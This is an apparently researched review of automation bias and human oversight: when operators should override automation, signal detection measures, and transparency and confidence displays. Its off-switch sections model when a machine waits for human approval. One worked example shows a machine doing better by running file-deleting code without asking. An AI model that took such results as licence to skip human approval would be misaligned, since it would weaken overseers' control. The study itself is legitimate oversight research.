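Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work Aerossurance summarises, would ask whether the person perceived the risk and whether they were willing to accept it, instead of labelling them complacent. These questions are more useful because information can help someone who did not perceive the risk, whereas someone who knowingly accepted it made a judgement that may or may not have been sensible.

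The list of necessary readings in the life-support experiment only partly answers the objection. Manzey and colleagues based it on Moray and Inagaki's idea of "eutactic" sampling, which means looking about as often as one should. The list defines a complete check but does not show that one is worth the effort. The requirement to make one came from the researchers, who told the students to check every diagnosis. Students who skipped steps were therefore disobeying instructions, whether or not they were using their time badly.

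*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and calculates the most efficient way to divide attention between them. Applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. This is consistent with complacency, but they may just have been learning to manage several tasks at once. Their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should get worse as people grow used to a reliable machine.

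Oddly, the best strategy in the same model does not depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas reliability is decisive in the invented example. If the machine there were wrong once in 100 cases, checking everything would be worthwhile even at five hours per error. How an operator is judged therefore depends heavily on which costs a researcher puts into the model, and researchers using different models could reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour.

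Better evidence would come from setting the standard before the failure, recording where people look, and then changing the conditions. Sensible operators should check more when errors become more frequent or more serious, and less when checking becomes harder. Of these conditions, Manzey and colleagues varied only the difficulty of checking in their first experiment, and either laziness or good sense could explain the decline in checking they found. If people still skipped the hard checks when a missed error had much worse consequences, that would be evidence of bias. In the second life-support experiment, students who had already seen the aid fail sensibly checked more thoroughly. Lee's operators watched automation more closely when they distrusted it, which was also sensible to the extent that their distrust followed real faults.

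The objection is also much weaker once the operator has opened the readings. Saving effort is a reason to leave a reading closed, but there is little point in opening it and then ignoring it. The 11 students who did this spent time on a complete check without benefiting from it, so they are the experiment's best evidence for something other than sensible sampling. However, they may have opened the readings only because they had been told to, and giving each one little thought may have been reasonable after 18 correct diagnoses. Experimenters could test this by paying students for every wrong diagnosis they catch. If the students then began to take in the readings, the inattention would look more like a choice about effort than a failure of perception.

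Operators who see a reading that contradicts the automation and deliberately discount it are not necessarily biased, because the reading may be false. One of the nine malfunctions in the simulated plant was a defective sensor, and readings on real equipment can also be wrong. To judge the operators' decision, we need to know how often the automation and the reading are each wrong, and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

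## When overriding is the right decision

An operator has to decide whether to override before finding out whether the automation was wrong. Even a reckless override can turn out to be correct, so it is fairer to judge the decision by the evidence the operator had at the time than by the outcome. When there are only two possible actions, this judgment requires a short calculation.

### The odds rule

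The operator starts with the odds that the advice is right and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the contrary evidence. This ratio is how likely the evidence would be if the advice were right, divided by how likely it would be if the advice were wrong. The closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the case against the advice. If the resulting odds are above 1, the advice is still more likely to be right than wrong, and the operator should comply, provided that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

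Suppose the automation's advice is right 90 per cent of the time, so the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. A gauge that is right 80 per cent of the time, and whose errors are independent of the automation's, contradicts the advice. The gauge would do this 20 per cent of the time if the advice were right and 80 per cent if it were wrong, so the contradiction divides the odds by four, to 2.25 to 1. The operator should still comply, although the advice will be wrong in nearly a third of such cases. If the advice is right only 70 per cent of the time in cases like this one, the same gauge reading cuts the odds from about 2.3 to 1 to about 0.6 to 1, which justifies an override. With a single contrary cue of this kind, the operator should follow whichever source is more accurate.

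An operator deciding whether to override should judge the automation by how reliable it is in cases like the present one. The GPS on the Royal Majesty had a good record, but an officer who knew that it had lost its satellite signal should have started with much lower odds that it was right. Information that only the operator has can help in the same way, by showing that the present case is one the automation handles badly.

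Several weak cues can together justify an override that none of them would justify alone. If a second independent gauge, also right 80 per cent of the time, contradicts the advice too, the odds that the advice is right fall from 2.25 to 1 to about 0.56 to 1. An operator who compares each gauge separately with the automation's record will wrongly dismiss both. The second officer of the Royal Majesty may have made a similar mistake with the missing buoy and the lights.

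But the multiplication is valid only if the sources err independently. Two gauges fed by the same faulty sensor count as one source. For the same reason, the silence of the ship's position alarm provided almost no additional evidence.

If one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the operator should override when the odds that the advice is right are lower than the harm from following wrong advice divided by the harm from a needless override. When those odds are 2.25 to 1, an override makes sense if following wrong advice would be more than 2.25 times as bad as overriding needlessly. Slowing a ship down to check its position does little harm, so it takes little evidence to justify. Shutting down an engine is more serious, and both the evidence and, by the pilots' own account, the potential harm weighed against doing so in the 1998 simulation.

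### More overrides and more errors

The rule applies to an operator who already has the contrary evidence. It does not settle the separate question of whether a designer should arrange for only the operator to have that evidence. A hypothetical case shows how the two answers can differ.

An automated system plans 1,000 missions. In 100 of them, the operator knows of a hazard, and the system's advice is wrong unless it has the hazard data. In 20 others, the system fails in a way nobody could foresee. If the designer gives the system the data, it errs only 20 times, and a rather passive operator catches four of these errors. If the designer withholds the data, the operator also has to catch the 100 errors caused by the hazards and becomes more alert.

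| | System has the hazard data | Only the operator has it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 120 |
| Hazard errors caught | none arise | 55 of 100 |
| Unforeseen failures caught | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Interventions | 4 | 69 |
| Errors left | 16 | 51 |

Withholding the data from the automation more than triples the number of errors that get through, even though it makes the operator look much better. Interventions rise from 4 to 69, all of them correct, and the correct rejection rate rises from 20 to 57.5 per cent. That rate is a good way to compare operators who face the same recommendations, but here the designer has added 100 bad ones.

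Withholding information from the automation means that operators catch ten more unforeseen failures, but it also causes 45 extra hazard errors. It is therefore worthwhile only if an unforeseen failure does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a hazard error. That is possible, since a failure nobody planned for may be the kind that destroys the vehicle.

The example assumes that the operator never overrides good advice, that every override leads to the right action, and that the system deals perfectly with any hazard it knows about. The first assumption favours withholding, because an operator who has learned to distrust the system will probably reject some good advice too. If the more alert operator rejects 5 per cent of the 880 correct recommendations, the 44 added errors bring the total to 95. If a needless override is as harmful as an ordinary error, an unforeseen failure would now have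 to do 8.9 times as much harm as an ordinary error for withholding to be the better choice.

The operator's skill at spotting hazards matters just as much. With no false overrides, the operator would have to catch 90 of the 100 hazards, instead of 55, to bring total errors back to 16. Withholding also looks better if hazards are rare. With 20 hazards per 1,000 missions and the same catch rates, it would add nine errors and prevent ten. However, the system's frequent errors are supposed to keep the operator alert, so expecting the same alertness with a fifth as many hazards would be optimistic.

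If the system had the hazard data and the operator were as alert as when it is withheld, only six errors would get through, fewer than in either column of the table. All of the benefit in the example comes from the operator's alertness. Withholding the data is only one way to produce that alertness, and it causes the system to make more errors.

### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory lets researchers measure discrimination and response bias separately. The operator feels some degree of suspicion about each recommendation. Wrong advice arouses more suspicion on average, but some right advice looks odd and some wrong advice looks fine. The operator rejects the advice when suspicion passes a threshold. Discrimination (d′) is the difference between the average suspicion for wrong advice and for right advice, in standard deviations. Response bias depends on where the operator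 sets the threshold.

Both can be estimated from two rejection rates. In the standard model, where suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected). The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The two invented operators in the introduction each rejected ten of 100 recommendations. One rejected eight of the ten wrong recommendations and two of the 90 right ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.9. The other rejected one of the ten wrong recommendations and nine of the 90 right ones. That is 10 per cent of each, which gives a d′ of zero, the same as the coin-tosser's.

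*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) gives the standard formula for the best threshold. Applied to advice, the threshold is the odds that the advice is right, multiplied by the loss from a needless override and divided by the loss from following wrong advice. Each loss is the difference in value between the right and the wrong response in that situation. As in the odds rule, the operator should reject the advice when the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by a factor greater than the threshold. When the advice is right 90 per cent of the time and the losses are equal, the threshold is 9, which is higher than the factor of 4 supplied by the contrary gauge in the first example.

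An operator should be reluctant to override reliable automation. If following wrong advice is as harmful as a needless override, an ideal operator with a respectable d′ of 2 would reject about 46 per cent of wrong recommendations when one in ten recommendations is wrong, but only about 10 per cent when one in 100 is. If following wrong advice were ten times as harmful as a needless override, the 10 per cent would rise to about 44. A low rate of rejecting wrong recommendations is therefore weak evidence of automation bias unless we also know how often the automation is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

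People can also err by overriding automation that is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. When an AI system contradicted a person's first choice, the person adopted its advice in 34 per cent of cases where it was right and 20 per cent where it was wrong. People therefore distinguished only weakly between good and bad advice (a d′ of about 0.4) and had a strong tendency to reject both. By the paper's figures, the AI was right in roughly 62 per cent of these disagreements and people ended up right in about 52 per cent, so they would have done better to accept the AI's advice every time. However, they had already made their own choice before the AI contradicted them, and someone supervising a running process often has not.

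Measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in how much evidence users demand, because two ways of presenting advice can change that threshold and still lead to equally accurate decisions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) addresses this problem. The difference in thresholds would start to matter if errors became more frequent or more serious.

Signal detection theory also puts a limit on what an independent source can add. It uses d′ to measure how well an observer or a machine can tell two possible situations apart. If the automation and the operator use unrelated evidence about the same situation, their best combined d′ is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. Suppose the automation has a d′ of 2 and the operator has a d′ of 1. When both situations are equally common and the costs are equal, the automation alone would be right 84 per cent of the time and the operator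 alone 69 per cent. Together they could reach about 87 per cent. This gain comes from combining the evidence, so a machine with both sources could achieve it too. If the automation passes on only a yes or a no, as an alarm does, the operator loses some of the automation's evidence and will usually fall short of the maximum.

### Measuring the operator's own contribution

Douer and Meyer's main proposal is a measure of how much of a decision comes from the person. They call it causal responsibility, and their worked example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while a human decides whether to engage. For a system like this, where the automation gives one of two classifications and the human makes the final choice, the formula is:

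Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the human's choice and Y is the automation's classification. The entropy H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each option, measures how uncertain we are about the choice in advance. It is one bit for an even chance of two options and zero for a certainty. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the choice that remains, on average, once we know the classification. The measure, H(X|Y)/H(X), is the share of the uncertainty about the choice that the classification does not remove. It is 0 if the classification completely determines the choice and 1 if the two are independent.

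The measure captures how much the automation influences the operator's choices, not whether those choices are good. An operator who accepts or rejects each recommendation by coin toss scores 1, while one who always does the opposite of what the automation recommends scores 0, because the advice still determines every choice.

Suppose that in the 1,000 missions the system chooses between two plans, recommends them equally often, and is overridden equally often on each. The operator's score is then about 0.04 when the system has the hazard data and about 0.36 when it does not. By this measure, withholding the data gives the operator a much more meaningful role, but it also triples the number of errors.

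The measure is more useful for testing whether a person has a real role. Douer and Meyer calculated it for a perfectly rational operator whose evidence is independent of the automation's and who values the outcomes in the same way. In their numerical example, the human's share falls below 20 per cent when the automation's d′ is more than twice the human's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times the human's. A low score can therefore result from good decisions. Douer and Meyer conclude that people contribute significantly only when they add something the automation lacks, such as an independent source of information or better judgement about what to do.

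People may contribute more to a decision than they should. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) ran two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with the help of systems of differing quality. The model predicted their behaviour well, except that participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was better at it, and so influenced the result too much.

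### A machine that chooses whether to defer

In the cases so far, the operator could always override. Some machines could instead choose whether to consult the operator. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) presents a simple mathematical model in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. A robot designed to satisfy the human's preferences, but uncertain what they are, does best to wait if the human is rational. This result depends on the human knowing everything the robot knows.

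Garber, Subramani and colleagues removed that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their version, chance first picks a state of the world, and the human and the machine each make an observation that may reveal only part of it. The machine then acts, switches itself off or waits. If it waits, the human either lets it act or turns it off. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. The researchers work out which pair of strategies gives the highest average payoff, and how often the machine waits under it.

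In one example, a machine writes code to delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the operating system is old or new, and the machine has information showing which of the two its code will work on. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it has a payoff of 0.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
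| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person does best to allow the code on the new system and block it on the old one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the machine runs old-system code without asking and waits only when it has written new-system code. The machine therefore should not always defer, even though the person is perfectly rational and has relevant private information.

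Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine's observation contains nothing about the state beyond what the human's observation already reveals, there is a best pair of strategies in which the machine always waits. If the human's observation adds nothing to the machine's, there is a best pair in which the machine never waits. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the machine less does not always make the machine wait more often, and they construct games in which each change makes it wait less often.

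One of these games bears directly on withholding information. An assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a program, at the risk of adding new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only the programmer knows which. The program is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs, and only the assistant can see how many. For few, some and many bugs respectively, letting the assistant go ahead has a payoff of 2, 3 or 4 if the programmer is a novice and −4, −1 or 2 if the programmer is an expert. The last row of the next table is not in their example but follows from the same payoffs.

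| What the assistant can see | When it waits | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Few, some or many bugs | Two thirds of the time | 11/6 |
| Few, or more than a few | One third of the time | 5/3 |
| Nothing about the bugs | Always | 3/2 |

When the assistant's view is blurred, it defers less, because it can no longer identify the middle case, in which the programmer's answer matters. When it sees nothing, it defers every time. The payoff falls at each step. In this game nobody gains the information the assistant loses, whereas an operator with private hazard data has the information the automation lacks. Even so, it has been proved that, in general, giving either player more information can never lower the best average payoff the two can achieve.

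The theorem assumes ideal players who are rational, want the same thing, know the rules of the game and play a single round in which asking carries no penalty. Real operators can get bored, miss a reading they have just opened, or trust a machine because it has been right 18 times in a row, so the theorem cannot show that withholding information fails with them. It does show that any benefit from withholding must come from a departure from its assumptions, as it does in the 1,000 missions, where the operator becomes more alert.

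Garber and colleagues consider one less capable human, who infers nothing from the machine's decision to ask. Giving the machine more information still cannot lower the best achievable payoff, although giving this human more information sometimes can. However, this human's error is not automation bias, which is giving too much weight to the machine's output.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows the harm that can result when an operator would ignore a robot's request for oversight. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item off a shelf at high speed. The payoff is 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way, which the operator thinks has a 30 per cent chance of happening. Her expected payoff from the grasp is 49, so she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. The robot's sensors have detected that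 the bracket is failing. But asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change her decision, so the robot does not ask, and the load falls. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, it would ask and she would stop it, for a loss of 100 instead of 840.

Under the odds rule, a prompt for the operator's approval is strong evidence that something is wrong if the machine prompts only in that case, and no evidence if it prompts every time. A designer who makes the operator approve every action therefore removes a cue that might have justified an override.

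The assumption that both players want the same thing matters too. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, models an organisation that can act on an algorithm's prediction or pass the decision to an employee who has private information but may weigh the outcomes differently. Handing over the decision is strictly better only if the private information can change the employee's choice and the organisation, given the same information, would agree with that choice in each case. Suppose the organisation wants to investigate any case with a risk above 50 per cent, while an employee who finds the work tedious investigates only above 70. If the private information shows the risk to be either 30 or 80 per cent, the employee should decide. If it shows 40 or 60, the employee will never investigate, so the information doesn't affect the decision.

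Xu finds that with such an employee, a less informative prediction can sometimes lead to better decisions than the most informative one. This supports limiting what the automation reports even when everyone is rational, but the argument depends on a conflict of interest. Before withholding information for this reason, a designer would need to know which way the operator leans and by how much.

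## Showing the automation's reasons, confidence and reliability

Operators who cannot tell right advice from wrong may need more information about it. A display can show the reasons for a recommendation, the automation's confidence in it, or a measure of how reliable the automation is under present conditions. Because this information comes from the automation itself, designers can add it without withholding data from the automation, which would make its advice worse. Experiments so far suggest that it helps people accept right advice more than it helps them reject wrong advice.

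### Three levels of transparency

Transparency means displaying the reasons for a recommendation and its expected results. Many researchers divide it into three levels, following a model that Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Level 1 shows the automation's goal and what it proposes to do. Level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds the projected outcome and its uncertainty. A ship's autopilot might show that it is about to turn five degrees to port (level 1), that the ship is half a mile to starboard of its track (level 2), and that the turn should bring the ship back to its track within half an hour (level 3).

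A group at the University of Western Australia has tested transparency with a task in which participants choose which of two uninhabited vehicles, such as a drone or a robot boat, to send on a mission. The vehicles differ in how long they take to arrive, how easy they are to detect and how much fuel they use. Each criterion has a percentage weight that changes from mission to mission. A map also shows four hazards or other conditions, such as thunderstorms. Each raises or lowers a vehicle's score on one criterion by a stated amount, but only if it lies on that vehicle's path.

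A decision aid called the Recommender does the arithmetic and proposes one vehicle as Plan A, with the other as Plan B. Sometimes it omits a relevant hazard or miscalculates its effect, for example by adding 10 minutes to a journey that a storm should lengthen by 14. Only some of these errors are large enough to make it recommend the wrong vehicle.

An omitted hazard is much like accidental operator-only information, because the participant can see it on the map but the Recommender has left it out of the calculation. With high transparency, the participant can also see this omission, because the display puts a symbol above the relevant score for each hazard the Recommender has taken into account.

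### Better at accepting, no better at rejecting

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 students and members of the public each completed 120 missions. The Recommender's information was accurate on 65 per cent of missions for about half the participants and on 90 per cent for the rest. Participants knew only that the Recommender was "reasonably" or "highly" reliable. With medium transparency, they saw its final scores as bars, with a label marking the better vehicle on each criterion. With high transparency, they also saw what it had added or subtracted for each hazard.

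Participants accepted 94 per cent of correct recommendations with high transparency and 88 per cent with medium. With medium transparency, they accepted clearly fewer when the Recommender was less reliable, but with high transparency its reliability made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that transparency removed the extra disuse that unreliable automation causes.

That conclusion depends on strict scoring. A response counted as correct only if the participant chose the right vehicle and correctly judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Someone who accepted the right plan but misjudged the information counted as a failure, so the lower rate does not reflect disuse alone. The high-transparency display also made judging the information much easier, since it showed the numbers to compare with the map.

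More transparency did not help participants reject wrong advice. When the Recommender was highly reliable, they rejected 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations with high transparency and 67 per cent with medium. When it was less reliable, those with high transparency rejected 76 per cent. Gegoff and colleagues interpret the gap between 76 and 65 per cent as misuse of the more reliable Recommender that transparency failed to prevent. The evidence that this gap is specific to high transparency is weak. The interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant, and the more reliable Recommender gave each participant at most 12 wrong recommendations. Rejecting somewhat less advice is also sensible when automation is seldom wrong.

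*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) used simpler scoring, in which participants only had to choose the right vehicle. Each of the 131 undergraduates completed 100 missions with low transparency, which showed little more than the weights, and 100 with high transparency. The Recommender was right on 75 per cent of missions. About half of the students also saw a label for its confidence. Among students who did not see the label, high transparency raised acceptance of right advice from 85 to 91 per cent, so the benefit does not depend on the stricter scoring. Rejection of wrong advice barely changed, from 72 to 73 per cent.

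Discrimination (d′) nevertheless rose from 1.79 to 2.18. People got better at telling right advice from wrong, but they also became more willing to agree, so they did not reject more of the wrong advice. In the standard signal detection model, the gain in discrimination would have raised the rejection of wrong advice by about six percentage points if their threshold for agreeing had stayed the same. The shift towards agreement cancelled nearly all of this increase and led people to accept more of the right advice instead.

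If following wrong advice and overriding right advice are equally bad, and three recommendations in four are right, the students were too ready to override with either display. The shift under high transparency would then have brought them closer to the best threshold. The same shift could be dangerous where following wrong advice does far more harm than a needless override.

Wrong advice seems to have misled some of the students. In practice missions without the Recommender, they chose the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time, more often than when the Recommender gave them wrong advice. Over all missions, students who saw no confidence labels were right about 82 per cent of the time with low transparency and 86 or 87 per cent with high. So the aid may have helped little when it didn't show its reasons. The practice missions were few and came first, while the students were still learning,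 so a fairer comparison might make the aid look worse.

### Letting operators ask for the reasons

People might pay more attention to reasons they have asked for. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 undergraduates and a Recommender that was right on 80 per cent of missions. The researchers fixed the level of transparency on some missions and let the students choose it on others.

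The students chose high transparency on only 39 per cent of these missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although there was no penalty for doing so. Thirty-three of the 161 never chose it. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not improve discrimination compared with either fixed level.

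High transparency had less effect than before. In the first experiment, it made students more inclined to agree with the Recommender but did not significantly improve their discrimination. The researchers suspected this was because the design gave students six seconds to look at the weights and hazards before any advice appeared, and mixed missions with low and high transparency. In the second experiment, they removed the preview and put each transparency level in its own block. High transparency then improved discrimination among students who used it in their last block, but not among those who used it in their first. People may need practice before they can use the extra detail.

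The researchers also pooled six of their group's experiments and found that, on average, high transparency made people better at telling right advice from wrong, and also more inclined to agree with advice. The improvement came from people accepting more of the right advice, as the amount of wrong advice they rejected did not change significantly.

The pooled result is good evidence about only one kind of task, because all six experiments used nearly the same one. The pool also seems to leave out a 2021 vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which higher transparency made discrimination worse. Other researchers have found benefits, including Mercado and colleagues in a related vehicle task in 2016. Tatasciore and colleagues reported in 2024 that studies of experts, such as those in nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have generally found that transparency improves performance.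 But those experts often supervised a continuing process, whereas the students judged a series of separate recommendations.

### Why reasons can make wrong advice more convincing

When a recommendation is wrong, the reasons displayed with it are wrong too. If the Recommender omits a hazard, the display shows a false score, and may label the wrong vehicle as better and outline its bar in green. Everything in the display then supports the recommendation except a missing symbol, which the participant can notice only by checking the map. Under the odds rule, reasons that contain the same mistake as the advice are not independent evidence for it, however detailed. If the Royal Majesty's autopilot had displayed its reasoning at all three levels, the reasoning would have looked sensible, because the autopilot would have calculated every figure from the same false position.

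People can also use the automation's reasons as a substitute for checking its advice. In a similar vehicle task, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, let participants verify the advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. Participants with more transparency used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. They avoided the penalty without losing accuracy, and may well have needed the calculator less after seeing the reasons. But they seem to have used the reasons as a substitute for the calculator rather than as an additional check. Participants verified more, and rejected more wrong advice, when more money depended on the decision. The students in the 2025 study did not respond to higher stakes in this way.

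Trust is a less convincing explanation. Across the five pooled experiments that allowed a comparison, participants trusted the Recommender more with high transparency, but Gegoff and colleagues found no such effect. Their participants did decide faster with high transparency, averaging 13.5 seconds instead of 18, and were fastest when the Recommender was also highly reliable. They may have skimmed the reasons, or read them without taking in the error. Gegoff and colleagues could not tell which, and suggest tracking participants' eyes or hiding the information until they ask for it. The life-support experiments hid readings in this way and found both kinds of failure. Researchers can also test whether the recommendation stops people using the reasons by showing the reasons without it, as the same laboratory did later.

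### Confidence that is informative enough to act on

Reasons help an operator check a recommendation, and a confidence label indicates how much checking it needs. Of the 131 students in the 2024 experiment, 67 saw such a label. They learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent, and these figures were accurate. These students used the labels, but the labels made no difference overall, as d′ was 1.98 with labels and 1.99 without.

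| Label | Advice that was right | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | Missions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 60% | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | 82% |
| Highly confident | 90% | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | 88% |

When the label was "somewhat confident", students rejected more advice, both right and wrong, and were no better at telling the two apart. Within each level of confidence, the label changed only their response bias.

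The lower rejection rate for highly confident advice is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, an ideal operator who was no better than the students at telling them apart would have rejected only about 37 per cent of the wrong advice given with high confidence. The students would have done slightly better by accepting every highly confident recommendation, which would have got 90 per cent of those missions right.

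Spain and Bliss (2009) found a similar shift in a target detection task, reported in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*. They showed 41 undergraduates simulated radar images for one second each, followed by an aid's confidence that a target was present. Students falsely reported a target on 26 per cent of the clear images that had none when the aid was 25 per cent confident, and on 63 per cent when it was 75 per cent confident. It made sense to report more targets when confidence was higher, because the confidence figures matched how often targets were present, although Spain and Bliss compare the result to automation bias. With poor images, students made more false reports if the researchers had described the aid as advanced instead of obsolete. This is harder to justify, because the aid's confidence was equally accurate in both cases.

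Confidence information had a much clearer benefit for professional pilots. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its continually updated confidence. The pilots who saw its confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and were better at judging the aid's accuracy. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

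The confidence labels were much more informative in the experiment with pilots than in the vehicle task. In the vehicle task, "somewhat confident" lowered the odds that the advice was right from 3:1 to 1.5:1, so students still needed evidence of their own to justify an override. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) point out that the pilots' aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low. Low confidence therefore meant odds of 3:1 against the advice, which would justify an override with no other evidence if wrongly rejecting the advice were as bad as wrongly accepting it.

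A common strategy among the pilots was to reject all low-confidence advice. A pilot who does this does not try to tell good low-confidence advice from bad, and so rejects the quarter of it that is right. But over a series of flights, most of the advice rejected this way is wrong. Becoming more or less willing to accept advice according to its confidence label can therefore improve discrimination overall, if the label separates right advice from wrong sharply enough.

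Other differences may have contributed. The pilots could see whether their response was working and change it, while the students made one choice per mission. The pilots also had to fly the aircraft, and people with other tasks may depend more on a confidence display because they have less time to check the advice. Stalls matter in the cockpit, but counting them does not separate discrimination from response bias.

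A confidence display does not help in every task. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) tested several designs, including faces, with people choosing prescription drug plans, and found no difference in trust or performance compared with no display. Operators may also ignore a clear warning. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants could let a drone inspect a road for potholes automatically or inspect it themselves. Bad weather made the automatic inspection less accurate than their own. A reliability indicator showed the drop, but participants who received no other prompt kept relying on the automatic inspection. Groups that also received prompts discriminated better in the bad weather, though their accuracy was not significantly higher. The prompts may have helped because they were adaptive, whereas the word "Verify", which had no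 effect on Skitka's students, appeared beside every directive.

Confidence information is also least reliable when information that only the operator has matters most. The 2024 paper notes that an aid's confidence can be wrong if the aid has missed something or has no access to it. On the Royal Majesty, a confidence display that compared the autopilot's position with the GPS receiver's would have shown high confidence until the ship ran aground.

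## Removing or delaying the recommendation

Adding reasons or a confidence label leaves the recommendation on the screen for the operator to agree with. A designer can instead remove the recommendation, or delay it until the operator has thought about the problem. Either way, the automation keeps all its data, so it avoids the extra errors that withholding hazard data caused in the 1,000 missions.

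The mildest version is a status display, which reports what the automation has found and leaves the operator to decide what to do. A critiquing system comments on a plan the operator has already made. Other designs give the automation's full advice, but only after the operator has reached a first judgement.

### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Ice can make an aircraft's wing or tailplane stall, meaning that the surface suddenly loses lift. The two kinds of stall call for roughly opposite responses. Lowering the nose helps an aircraft recover from a wing stall but can worsen a tailplane stall, so a pilot who is wrong about where the ice is may do harm by reacting promptly.

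Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two kinds of aid for in-flight icing on 27 pilots. Nine had a status display showing where the ice was, nine had a command display showing how to respond, and nine had no aid. Each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane, and four had no ice. The aids were right 70 per cent of the time.

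*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter co-wrote, gives the stall rates for the two displays combined. Pilots without an aid stalled 30 per cent of the time. Pilots with an aid stalled 18 per cent of the time when its information was accurate and 89 per cent when it was wrong.

For an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time, those two rates average about 39 per cent, so the pilots would have done better with no aid. The aid would have had to be right about 83 per cent of the time to break even, which is close to the break-even point of roughly 80 per cent in the student flight simulation. The calculation assumes that the aid's errors fell evenly across the approaches and that pilots would treat a more accurate aid the same way.

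The pilots probably had little to check the aid against. In a survey Bragg and colleagues also report, 93 per cent of the 386 regional airline pilots who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but a pilot cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit. In the simulator, a pilot who doubted the aid had to judge from the feel of the aircraft, under time pressure. The 89 per cent may therefore be due as much to pilots lacking other evidence as to their failing to use it.

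Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm with command displays than with status displays, and more when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. They therefore suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. However, pilots with a status display that gave wrong information also did worse than pilots with no aid.

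The advantage of status displays is also uncertain. Each group had only nine pilots, and the later icing experiment with instructor pilots did not reproduce it. Bragg and colleagues recommend choosing the display to suit the situation. A command display may be better when the pilot has to act at once, even at the risk of error, and a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would be disastrous.

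### Flight plans and targets

A recommendation can still mislead people who have more time. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had professional pilots replan flights around bad weather. Some sketched their own routes and had the computer calculate consequences such as fuel use. Others had a computer that could also propose a route. When the proposal was poor, pilots who saw it were more likely to choose a poor route than pilots who had to sketch their own first. The proposal seems to have influenced which alternatives pilots looked at, so part of the harm occurred before they compared routes.

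Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared information with advice more directly in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants matched enemy targets with units that could attack them. One form of automation only organised the information, while three others recommended decisions. When the automation was more reliable, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended decisions than if it only organised information. When it was less reliable, its errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of automation.

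Removing the recommendation seems to help most when the automation is good enough that people stop questioning it, provided the underlying data is correct. A participant with correct raw data can recover from a bad recommendation, but incorrect data will also mislead someone who decides without a recommendation. In the icing experiment, for example, the status display could be wrong about where the ice was.

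### Letting the operator go first

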